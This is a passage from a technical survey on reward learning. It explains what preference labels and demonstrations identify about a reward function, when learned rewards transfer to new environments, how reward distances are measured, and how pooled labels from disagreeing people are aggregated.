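This offset is no longer potential shaping. A potential of −5 on B would add 5 to the replies to B, but it would also subtract 5 from P2, the reply that leads to B, so the total would stay at 1.5. The comparison of P1 with P2 fixes their reward difference at 1, which rules out that subtraction. A single-turn task has no earlier reply whose reward would need correcting, so every prompt offset is harmless. Here, an offset rewards the policy for steering the user towards prompts on which the reward model happens to give high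 scores.

Developers often avoid the problem by never adding up rewards across turns. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the common practice of treating all earlier turns as a fixed context and training only the last reply. This removes the arbitrary offset, but it also ignores how a reply affects later turns, as when a confusing first reply makes the rest of the conversation harder. It also creates a coverage problem, because the earlier turns in the data came from another policy, while the trained model will have to continue conversations that contain its own replies.

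Knox and colleagues note that this practice amounts to setting γ to 0, and that it makes more sense if labellers judge regret. A labeller who foresees where each reply leads would compare 3 with 1.5 and prefer P1 to P2 by 1.5 instead of 1. The fitted function is then an advantage function, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is optimal for the whole conversation. Judging regret requires labellers to predict the user's next question and how well the model will answer it, which they may be unable to do.

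One could also shift the scores so that the best reply to every prompt gets 0. If labellers judge regret, this restores the true advantages and makes it safe to add the scores across turns. But if they judge each reply on its own, the shift erases any real difference between reaching an easy prompt and reaching a hard one. Knox and colleagues advise against the shift because developers rarely know which way their labellers are judging.

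Comparing whole conversations with the same first prompt would distinguish r from r′ directly. Under r, the conversation (P1, A1) beats (P2, B1) by 1.5, so 82% of labellers should prefer it, whereas under r′ it loses by 3.5, so only 3% should. With enough labels, this one pair determines the difference between the offsets of A and B, provided people judge a conversation by the sum of its turns.

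## What demonstrations identify, and when a reward carries over to a new environment

People reveal what they want through their actions as well as their answers to questions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain an agent's recorded behaviour. Copying the behaviour is simpler, but a copy gives little guidance once circumstances change, whereas a reward can be optimised again. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe two uses in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and then recommended routes that were 16–24% better. Economists used Danish car buyers' choices under very high car taxes to infer their preferences and predict what they would buy under lower taxes.

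The second use depends on the reward being right in conditions that nobody observed. Many rewards explain the same observed behaviour, and they can imply different behaviour in other conditions.

### Perfect demonstrators

Ng and Russell (2000), who introduced the problem to machine learning, noticed that a constant reward explains any behaviour, because every policy is optimal if every action earns the same. A reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for all others also works. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule is a convention, and the observed behaviour doesn't support it over any other.

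If we assume that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time, then the actions it never takes must be worse, which rules out the constant reward. A very large class of rewards still fits the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that any function Ψ of the state can be the value of behaving optimally from that state. Each optimal action must then have an expected reward of exactly Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and every other action can have any expected reward below its own value of this expression.

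In the small task from before, an agent goes from S to E through either M or N. The route through M earns 1 and then 0, and the route through N earns 0 and then 2. A perfect demonstrator always goes through N. We learn from this that the route through N is better, but the difference could be 0.01 or 100, just as with labels from people who never make mistakes.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

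As with preference labels, noise helps. The standard assumption is that the agent maximises its expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which is KL-regularised optimisation with a uniform reference policy. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] is the value of taking action a and V(s) = λ log Σ_a e^(Q(s, a)/λ) is the value of the state. V(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

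λ log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Log-probabilities therefore give differences in value, much as the log-odds of a choice give differences in reward. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the agent in the small task goes through N 73.1% of the time, so going through N is worth 1 more than going through M.

But Q combines the reward of a step with everything that follows it. Solving for the reward gives

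r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

and the behaviour doesn't tell us V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function of the state can take its place. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, and that reward produces the observed policy. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) numbers. One number per state stays free.

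In a one-step task there is no next state, and V(s) is simply the prompt offset. In longer tasks, the two V terms are potential shaping averaged over the possible next states. Three of the rewards that fit the small task are:

| Step | True reward | Front-loaded reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → M | 1 | 1 | −1.313 |
| M → E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S → N | 0 | 2 | −0.313 |
| N → E | 2 | 0 | 0 |
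| How often the agent goes through N | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

In the last column, V is zero everywhere, so the reward is log π. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of methods implicitly does something similar by treating the demonstrator as if it never looked ahead.

### The same result in economics

Economists reached this conclusion earlier, through *dynamic discrete choice* models. The agent in these models doesn't value randomness. It always picks the action with the highest sum of a reward, which the economist wants to learn, and a random shock that only the agent sees. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models produce identical behaviour for the same reward, so we couldn't tell from any record of actions which model is correct.

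Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved for these models that two rewards give the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a state potential. They also showed how to pick out a single reward, by assuming that one *anchor action* in each state has a known reward. In a famous study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost is known. If the anchor action a₀ earns 0, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for V alone:

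V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − λ log π(a₀ | s).

There is one such equation per state, and for γ below 1 these equations have a unique solution. Substituting V into the formula gives every other reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, because any observed behaviour is compatible with it, but Rawat and Rust warn that it is far from harmless. If we correctly assume that the step from S to M earns 1 and the step from M to E earns 0, but wrongly assume that the step from N to E earns 0, we recover the front-loaded reward. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, so we can't detect the mistake from them, but the mistake will matter if the task changes.

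### Evidence that separates reward from future value

To do better without an anchor, one needs evidence that separates the reward of a step from the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward can supply it if they have different discount factors or live in sufficiently different environments. In the small task, the log-odds of going through N are

(reward of S → N − reward of S → M) + γ(reward of N → E − reward of M → E).

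An agent with γ = 1 has log-odds of 1, and one with γ = 0.5 goes each way equally often, so its log-odds are 0. The only solution to the two equations is −1 for the first bracket and 2 for the second. N's attraction therefore comes from its second step, and the front-loaded reward is wrong.

The same argument applies in general. Each agent's behaviour gives a formula for the shared reward, with its own unknown V. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for every state and action but only two unknowns for every state. Identification succeeds exactly when these equations determine V up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the equivalent condition that identification fails if some shaping in the first environment changes the reward in exactly the same way as some shaping in the second.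 Such a match always exists if actions don't affect which state comes next. A chatbot's answers to unrelated questions don't affect which question comes next, so watching it under other mixtures of questions would never reveal the prompt offsets.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for an observer who can design the environments. It finds a reward on d states to within ε, using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). The paper assumes that the demonstrators act optimally, so the scale of the reward stays unknown, as does its level.

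A deadline can make a second environment unnecessary. Kim and colleagues (2021) consider an agent with a fixed number of steps, a reward that doesn't change over time and actions with certain outcomes. The agent's behavior changes as the deadline approaches. On the last step it has no future to consider, so its choices show differences in immediate reward. Earlier choices then allow rewards to be compared across states. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to e raised to its total reward, so the log of the ratio of two sequences' probabilities equals the difference between their total rewards.

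Cao and colleagues illustrate this with three states, which we can call X, Y and Z. One can go from X to Y or Z, from Y to X, and from Z to Y. Suppose for simplicity that the reward depends only on the state. Three possible routes through seven states are:

| Visits to X | Visits to Y | Visits to Z | Total reward minus that of the first route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Y − Z |
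| 4 | 3 | 0 | X + Y − 2Z |

The second row gives the difference between Y and Z, and the third then gives the difference between X and Z, so only a shared constant remains undetermined.

This works because the loops from X back to itself have lengths 2 and 3, which have no common factor. If every loop had an even length, the states would fall into two groups that the agent visits alternately. Adding c to the reward in one group and subtracting c/γ in the other would then leave behaviour unchanged. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, provided the available actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of next states.

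Fu and colleagues (2018) instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same, so any difference in their probabilities must come from where they lead. If outcomes are certain,

λ log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = γ(V(state after a) − V(state after a′)).

This is the same kind of graph as the comparison graph, with states in place of responses. Two states are joined if a single state can lead to either of them, because the agent's choice there reveals how their values compare. If the graph connects all states, V is known up to a constant, and so is the reward. Cao and colleagues show that this condition is necessary and sufficient when outcomes are certain. They also make its original statement more precise, since it was unclear about the role of actions.

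Fu and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning policy, using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), and treats g as the reward. Kang shows that even after perfect training the score equals log π, which one can estimate directly from the demonstrations. The split into g and h is correct only if the reward depends on the state alone, outcomes are certain, the graph is connected and training has converged. The split can be wrong when outcomes are random, because two actions can lead to different mixtures of states with the same average value.

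Neither of the two graph conditions holds for text. A language model never returns to an earlier partial response, so there are no loops, and each partial response has only one predecessor. Token choices therefore show only how the alternatives for the next token compare with each other, not how they compare with partial responses that began differently.

### People who discount inconsistently

All these results assume that the agent discounts by a constant factor per step. *Hyperbolic discounting*, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, seems to describe people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit of exercising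 gives 30 on the step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home.

The best policy for this person isn't obvious, because it depends on when one asks. Skalse and Abate define several versions of a noisy agent with such preferences and prove that, in general, its behaviour does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. Noisy demonstrations always contain enough information to do so when discounting is constant and the environment is fixed.

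### Which predictions survive a change

Let's return to the small task and ask what the agent would do if something changed. The true reward and the front-loaded reward both fit the original demonstrations:

| Change | Goes through N, true reward | Goes through N, front-loaded reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| A charge of 1 on the step from N to E | 50% | 50% |
| Halve the rewards of the final steps | 50% | 73.1% |
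| Lower the discount factor to 0.5 | 50% | 73.1% |
| The action at M now leads to N instead of E | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The two rewards still predict the same behavior after we subtract a known charge from both, because they still differ by potential shaping. Halving the final rewards can make their predictions diverge, because it lowers the total for the route through N by 1 under the true reward and by nothing under the front-loaded one. Similarly, a government that knows only how drivers behave could predict their response to a new toll, measured in units of their reward, more reliably than their response to a 10% change in a cost it has never observed separately.

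In the last row, the route through M becomes S → M → N → E. It's worth 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 under the true reward but 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 under the front-loaded one, so the best route under one reward is the opposite of the best route under the other. Shaping the reward correctly for the new task would add 2 to the step from M to N, because that step now enters the state with a potential of 2. The front-loaded reward lacks this correction because it was fitted when M led to E.

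Econometricians have studied in general which of these predictions, or *counterfactuals*, are safe. Rawat and Rust credit Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) with showing that important classes of them are identified even though the reward is not. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that behaviour identifies how much better one policy is than another in the original environment. To compute the difference, one can use log π as the reward. Always going through N beats always going through M by 2 − 1 = 1 under the true reward, and by −0.313 + 1.313 = 1 under log π. The value of a single policy is not identified, since always going through N is worth 2 under the true reward and −0.313 under log π.

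This is because shaping changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. The argument also applies when an agent loses access to some actions and must choose again among the rest, because the remaining actions keep their transition probabilities. It doesn't apply when those probabilities change, as the last row of the table shows.

### The transfer theorem

If the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, demonstrations identify even less about it. Suppose a courier can take a shortcut that is clear half the time and blocked otherwise. The courier earns 3 if it's clear and −1 if it's blocked, for an average of 1. A reward of −1 if it's clear and 3 if it's blocked has the same average. The courier has to decide before knowing the outcome, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. If the city then improves the road so that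 it is clear 90% of the time, the shortcut is worth 2.6 under the first reward and −0.6 under the second.

Suppose the data fix only the expected reward of each action, averaged over next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose outcome probabilities change and for any number, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that number as its expected reward in the new environment. The old average must stay the same and the new average must equal the chosen number, which gives two linear equations in the rewards of the individual outcomes. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. For example, rewards of −125.25 when the improved shortcut is clear and 127.25 when it's blocked give it an expected reward of −100.

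The theorem applies to any data that one could compute from the values Q(s, a), since these contain only expected rewards. This includes demonstrations, whether the agent is perfect or noisy. It also includes preference labels if people judge regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, because regret depends on whether taking the shortcut was a good decision, not on how it turned out.

It does not apply if people judge outcomes. Labellers who see one run with a clear road and another with a blocked road will prefer the clear run 98.2% of the time under the first reward and 1.8% of the time under the second. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories therefore identify the rewards of individual reachable steps, up to potential shaping. This is enough to find the best policy in a new environment that changes only the probabilities of steps that were already reachable.

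A learned reward can still fail to carry over if the new environment allows a transition that was impossible before, such as the step from M to N, because that transition has no labels. It can also fail if the discount factor changes. Comparisons of complete routes with γ = 1 can't distinguish the true reward from the front-loaded one, but the two lead to different predictions when γ = 0.5. Comparing the step from S to N with the step from S to M would distinguish them, if people judge only the rewards inside each clip.

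The theorem's strength comes from letting rewards vary with the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action removes the problem with the shortcut, but it doesn't make transfer safe, since the front-loaded reward already has that form. The requirement also still allows shaping by any potential when outcomes are random, because Cao and colleagues' formula shows that averaging over next states turns the shaping into a valid reward on states and actions. Skalse and colleagues suggest in their appendix that the requirement would instead rule out much of this shaping.

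Within a single response, a language model's environment cannot change, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply, and a new group of users may reply differently. Standard reward models score a response before the user replies, so they can't shift reward between possible replies. However, the offsets of later prompts remain a problem.

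### Small changes and small errors

The theorem allows arbitrarily extreme rewards, and the less the environment changes, the more extreme they must be to shift the average reward by a given amount. If the shortcut is clear 51% of the time instead of 50%, an average of −100 requires a reward of −5,049 on a clear road. Bounding the rewards therefore helps mainly when the environment changes little. If we know that all rewards lie between −5 and 5, the shortcut's average reward must be between 0.92 and 1.08 when it is clear 51% of the time, but could be anything from −2.2 to 4.2 when it is clear 90% of the time.

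Environments that are too similar, however, make the reward hard to recover because they magnify estimation error. In the earlier example, the discount factors were 1 and 0.5, and the difference between the final rewards was the difference in log-odds divided by the difference in discount factors. An error of 0.02 in the log-odds difference therefore becomes an error of 0.04 in the reward difference. With discount factors of 1 and 0.99, it becomes an error of 2, which is as large as the reward difference itself. Reducing the standard error of the log-odds to even 0.02 takes nearly 13,000 observed choices. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their equations can have a unique solution and still be too sensitive to errors to be useful.

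Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) address this concern by giving conditions for approximate transfer. They show that earlier guarantees, which assumed exact knowledge of the demonstrators' policies, can fail with a finite number of demonstrations. They replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much two environments differ, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that don't affect optimal behavior in each. If two experts come from sufficiently different environments, a reward under which both are nearly optimal will work approximately in any other environment. With only one expert, they guarantee approximate transfer for small changes to the transition probabilities.

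### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting a known reward from a learned one is a misleading way to compare them. The true and front-loaded rewards differ by 2 on two of the four steps, but they produce the same behaviour in the original task. A distance between rewards should ignore such differences.

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), removes shaping first and scale second. It replaces each reward by

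r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If one adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the changes to the four terms add up to zero, so all shaped versions of a reward turn into the same function. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a chosen set of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

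EPIC can be computed without a model of the environment because it pairs states at random. It therefore uses rewards for transitions that may be impossible, where a learned reward can have any value. It also treats the two shortcut rewards as different, although they produce the same behaviour as long as the road is clear half the time.

STARC, a family of distances from Skalse and colleagues (2024), also removes this second kind of difference, using the environment's transition probabilities. To compare two rewards, one member of the family replaces each step's reward with the advantage of its action under a fixed policy, divides each result by its overall size, and measures the distance between them. If the fixed policy chooses M and N equally often, the steps to them have advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 under both the true and the front-loaded reward, so the distance is 0. Doubling a reward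 doubles its advantages, and the division undoes this change.

STARC distances are useful mainly because they bound how much true reward a change of policy can lose. If the new policy scores at least as high as the old one under the learned reward, the loss of true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. There is also a lower bound, so when the distance is large, some such change would lose a large share of true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses these distances to study how far a wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward.

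The guarantee holds only for the environment that supplied the transition probabilities. The true and front-loaded rewards are at distance 0 in the original task, but optimizing them produces opposite routes once M leads to N. The EPIC distance between them would be nonzero if its set of transitions included the step from M to N, which is one advantage of including transitions that are impossible in the original task.

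For single responses, this version of STARC subtracts each prompt's average reward, then divides all the results by one number shared across prompts. The distance between the rewards r and r′ from the first example is therefore 0, although they select different responses when prompts A and B are pooled.

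## What is learned when no single reward produced the labels

Most of the results so far assume that a true reward produced the labels. Real labels come from people who disagree or who judge by different criteria, and some come from procedures in which nobody compared the two responses. Training still returns a reward function, and with unlimited data on connected responses, that function is usually unique up to the prompt offset. But it depends on how the pairs were chosen as well as on what people prefer.

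### The closest Bradley–Terry model

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* starts from the data instead of from a reward. For each compared pair, the data contain the probability that y beats y′ and the frequency with which the pair appears. A Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce all these probabilities exactly when the odds split into one positive factor per response:

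odds that y beats y′ = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The reward is then log h. This is the earlier cycle condition in another form, since the factors cancel around any loop of comparisons.

If the odds don't split in this way, the expected training loss is still a constant plus a positive multiple of

Σ over pairs of (how often the pair appears) × KL(true choice probability ‖ predicted choice probability).

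Training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with errors on frequently compared pairs counting for more. If some reward fits perfectly, these weights don't matter, because every divergence can be zero at once. Otherwise, the weights determine how the remaining error is distributed across pairs.

Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank the responses to prompt G. The first group ranks them G1, G2, G3, the second G2, G3, G1, and the third G3, G1, G2. Each labeller is perfectly consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer G1 to G2, two thirds prefer G2 to G3, and two thirds prefer G3 to G1. The fitted reward depends on how often each pair appears:

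| Share of comparisons (G1–G2, G2–G3, G3–G1) | Fitted rewards of G1, G2, G3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0, 0, 0 | All tied |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.37, 0, −0.37 | G1 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.37, 0.37, 0 | G2 |

All three rows are calculated with unlimited labels on every pair, so neither estimation error nor missing coverage explains the differences. In the second row, the model predicts that 68% of labellers prefer G1 to G3, but only 33% do. This error adds little to the training loss because only one comparison in ten is between G1 and G3.

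Balanced sampling only partly solves the problem. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out that when choices are binary, no design guarantees that the fit will cleanly recover the part of the log-odds that a single score can represent.

Such cycles occur in practice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyzes Chatbot Arena votes, which compare language models, and finds a cyclic component too large for sampling noise to explain. The votes come from many people and prompts, so the cycles need not exist in any one person's preferences.

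### How the construction of pairs sets the target

Developers sometimes build pairs without asking anyone to compare them, for instance by taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. If the two draws are independent given the prompt, the odds always split, and the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly with

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)) + C(x),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models produce y. A perfect fit is thus no evidence that the reward measures preference. If the strong model opens 40% of its answers with a summary and the weak one only 10%, such an opening adds log 4, or 1.39, to the reward, other things being equal. It does so whether or not readers like summaries.

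Best-of-N data, in which a judge picks the best of N sampled responses as the chosen one, have targets of their own. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* derives them for a judge who never makes mistakes. If the rejected response is a separate draw from the same policy, the target is the log of the probability that best-of-N returns y, divided by the probability that the policy produces y. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the worst-of-N probability takes the policy's place. For prompt A, with a policy that gives A1, A2 and A3 equal probability, the targets are:

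| Rejected response | N | A1 minus A2 | A2 minus A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draw | 2 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Separate draw | 4 | 1.47 | 2.71 |
| Worst of a separate set | 2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Worst of a separate set | 4 | 4.17 | 4.17 |

The table would be the same whether the judge's true rewards were 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0. Noise still sets the unit of the learned reward, but here it comes from the sampling procedure, which sometimes labels the worse response as chosen. The learned reward always ranks the responses correctly, so N doesn't affect which response best-of-n sampling picks, but it does affect KL-regularised optimisation. With separate draws, β = 1 and the sampling policy as the reference, the optimal policy is the best-of-N policy itself, so N determines how far training moves the model.

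The target gap between two responses also depends on the sampling policy. When the policy has many possible responses, the gap is about (N − 1) · log(F / F′), where F and F′ are the shares of the policy's responses that the first and second match or beat, respectively. If the policy produces more responses of intermediate quality, the gap between a good response and a bad one therefore widens, even when people's opinions of both stay the same.

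Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N samples as the chosen one, picking either a random response or the worst. The chosen response is then always the better of the two, and no finite reward minimises the loss. If the rewards are bounded, the fit approaches the fit for separate draws as N grows. The average squared difference between the two fits' reward gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 when the rejected response is random, and shrinks exponentially when it is the worst. But the target gaps also grow with N and eventually exceed any fixed bound, so the theorem shows that the two fits are close to each other without showing that either matches the formula.

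### What an even split can mean

If 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, the Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward difference of 0.04. That describes a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent, but it poorly describes two camps with firm and opposite views.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which data can tell such populations apart. They consider three possibilities, the third being that most people have no preference and answer at random because the form requires a choice:

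| Population | Choose the first response | Give the same answer when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the first response 51% of the time | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of 51% and 49% | 51% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% firmly prefer the first, the rest have no preference | 51% | 51% | 98% |

If each person makes one forced choice, the data identify only the first column, however many people answer. Asking the same people again measures how much of the disagreement persists. In the model, the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts an earlier answer, equals half the variance between people's average answers. Letting people abstain measures the share with no preference. Identifying both the variance and this share requires both repeated questions and an option to abstain.

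The result assumes that each person's repeated answers are independent of one another. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would look like a group with a firm preference. It also assumes that people without a preference choose each response equally often. If they favour the response shown first, even the 51% is misleading.

These cases call for different remedies. A developer might average out noise, train separate models for two camps, or rewrite a question on which most people have no view. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues found that using forced choices alone led to the right remedy about as often as guessing, while adding repeats and abstentions made it possible to identify all three. They used 512 ordinary labels per question, whereas preference datasets usually have one.

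### Pooled labels and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, a single reward fitted to their pooled labels ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, uniformly sampled pairs and a reward that can be set independently for each response. It also includes a small penalty on large rewards to ensure that a finite solution exists.

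Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case where a finite solution exists without a penalty. They allow any sampling distribution, provided that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from it. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which means that

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of labellers who prefer y to z,

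where z is a random opponent. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward.

The average depends on which opponents a response meets. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of labeller, each following Bradley–Terry with its own rewards. If we call the responses H1, H2 and H3, the rewards are:

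| Labellers | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

H2 has the highest average reward and narrowly beats H1, with 50.2% of the votes. But H1 beats H3 57.5% of the time, while H2 beats H3 52.0% of the time. If H1 and H2 are equally common among the sampled responses, the fit ranks H2 first when H3 makes up 2% of the sample and H1 first when H3 makes up 4%. A majority prefers H2 to each of the others, so the preferences contain no cycle.

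Shirali and colleagues tested how common such reversals are by estimating rewards for different groups of respondents in Pew opinion surveys and varying how often each answer option appeared in comparisons. This could change the ranking of options on 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option on 136. These figures depend on the choice model they used to turn survey answers into rewards.

Language models make the problem worse because they produce many versions of the same answer. Adding a paraphrase of H3 has much the same effect as sampling H3 twice as often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each response less weight the more near-copies it has. The preference labels don't determine when two responses count as close, so someone must decide that separately.

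Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the voting rule again. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many opponents they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule, and a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% majority.

Real reward models can't set the reward of each response independently, so they can violate even the weakest guarantee of a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one response below another even though every labeller prefers it. The same weights apply to all pairs, so the fit may misrank a unanimous pair to predict many others better.

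### Why pooled labels don't reveal the average preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their average value to people if people's deviations from that average are independent between responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Otherwise, the ranking can fail. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose this information has a value of 10 for the 20% of users who qualify and −1 for everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the fitted reward is lower for answers that include it.

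Populations with opposite average preferences can produce identical labels, so no better training method can fix this. If everyone prefers the first response by 0.04, it wins 51% of comparisons. It also wins 51% if 60% of people prefer it by 1.7 and 40% prefer the other by 5, although the average preference for it is then −0.98. This happens because the logistic function flattens out, so a very strong preference affects the win rate little more than a fairly strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the impossibility for labellers who never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice model with at least two types of labeller.

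Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, weighted sums are the only ways of combining people's rewards that give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person fails this test, because comparisons leave a free constant in each person's reward, and those constants can change who is worst off. The average is a weighted sum, but one could object that it lets a few intense preferences outweigh many mild ones. Each person's reward is also measured in units of that person's noise, so someone who chooses erratically counts for less in the average unless all labellers are equally noisy.

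Labels made by different criteria cause the same problem as labels from different people. In a public dataset from Anthropic, labellers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the criterion used for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time when trained on harmlessness labels alone, 52.4% when trained on helpfulness labels alone, and 25.1% when trained on both.

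They then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response and scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. For one version, this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The method treats the rewards of two responses as independent draws, an assumption that can't be tested with pairwise labels.

### What more data from each person adds

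Even a second label from the same person helps. Averaging the logistic function over people's preferences differs from applying it to their average preference, and the size of the difference depends mainly on how much their preferences vary. Shirali and colleagues estimate this variance from pairs of labels by the same person and use it to correct direct preference optimisation. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate, and they got better results with a stronger correction than the theoretical one.

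*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) concludes that one comparison per person identifies the average preference, and two identify the whole distribution of preferences. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the paper's assumptions supply information the labels lack about how strong each preference is. The paper describes each person by a vector of weights on known features and gives every vector length one.

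Suppose instead that every type of labeller judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that one can then learn the average reward from only the unanimous labels. With Bradley–Terry choices, the probability that all types choose y, divided by the probability that all choose y′, is e raised to the sum of the types' reward differences. For H1 and H2, the differences are 5 and −6, so the log-odds among unanimous labels are −1. Dividing by the number of types, two, gives the true average difference of −0.5.

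The two types agree on this pair only 0.9% of the time. With more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the optimum must discard the labels for every pair on which the types disagree. In a test with simulated preferences about length, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the effect of having fewer labels. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them would use all the labels, but it requires more models.

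Choices among three responses can reveal correlations between their utilities that pairwise choices can't. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that utilities follow a joint normal distribution, which allows them to be correlated, so someone who likes one response may tend to like another. Suppose all three responses have the same mean utility. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. If the utilities are independent and equally variable, each response wins a three-way choice a third of the time. If the first two are near-copies that people like or dislike together, the third wins about half the time and the copies share the rest.

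Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices identify all the means and correlations, apart from an overall scale and anything added equally to every utility. The rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT contain such choices, but splitting a ranking into separate pairs discards this information.

### Keeping the probabilities instead of a score

Another approach is to replace the single reward with a *general preference model*, which predicts the probability that y beats y′ directly and can therefore represent a cycle. The simplest version takes both responses together as input, so it requires a separate evaluation for every pair, and its prediction can depend on their order.

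Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a number. In two dimensions, if the vectors are (a, b) and (a′, b′), the log-odds that the first response beats the second are

a · b′ − b · a′.

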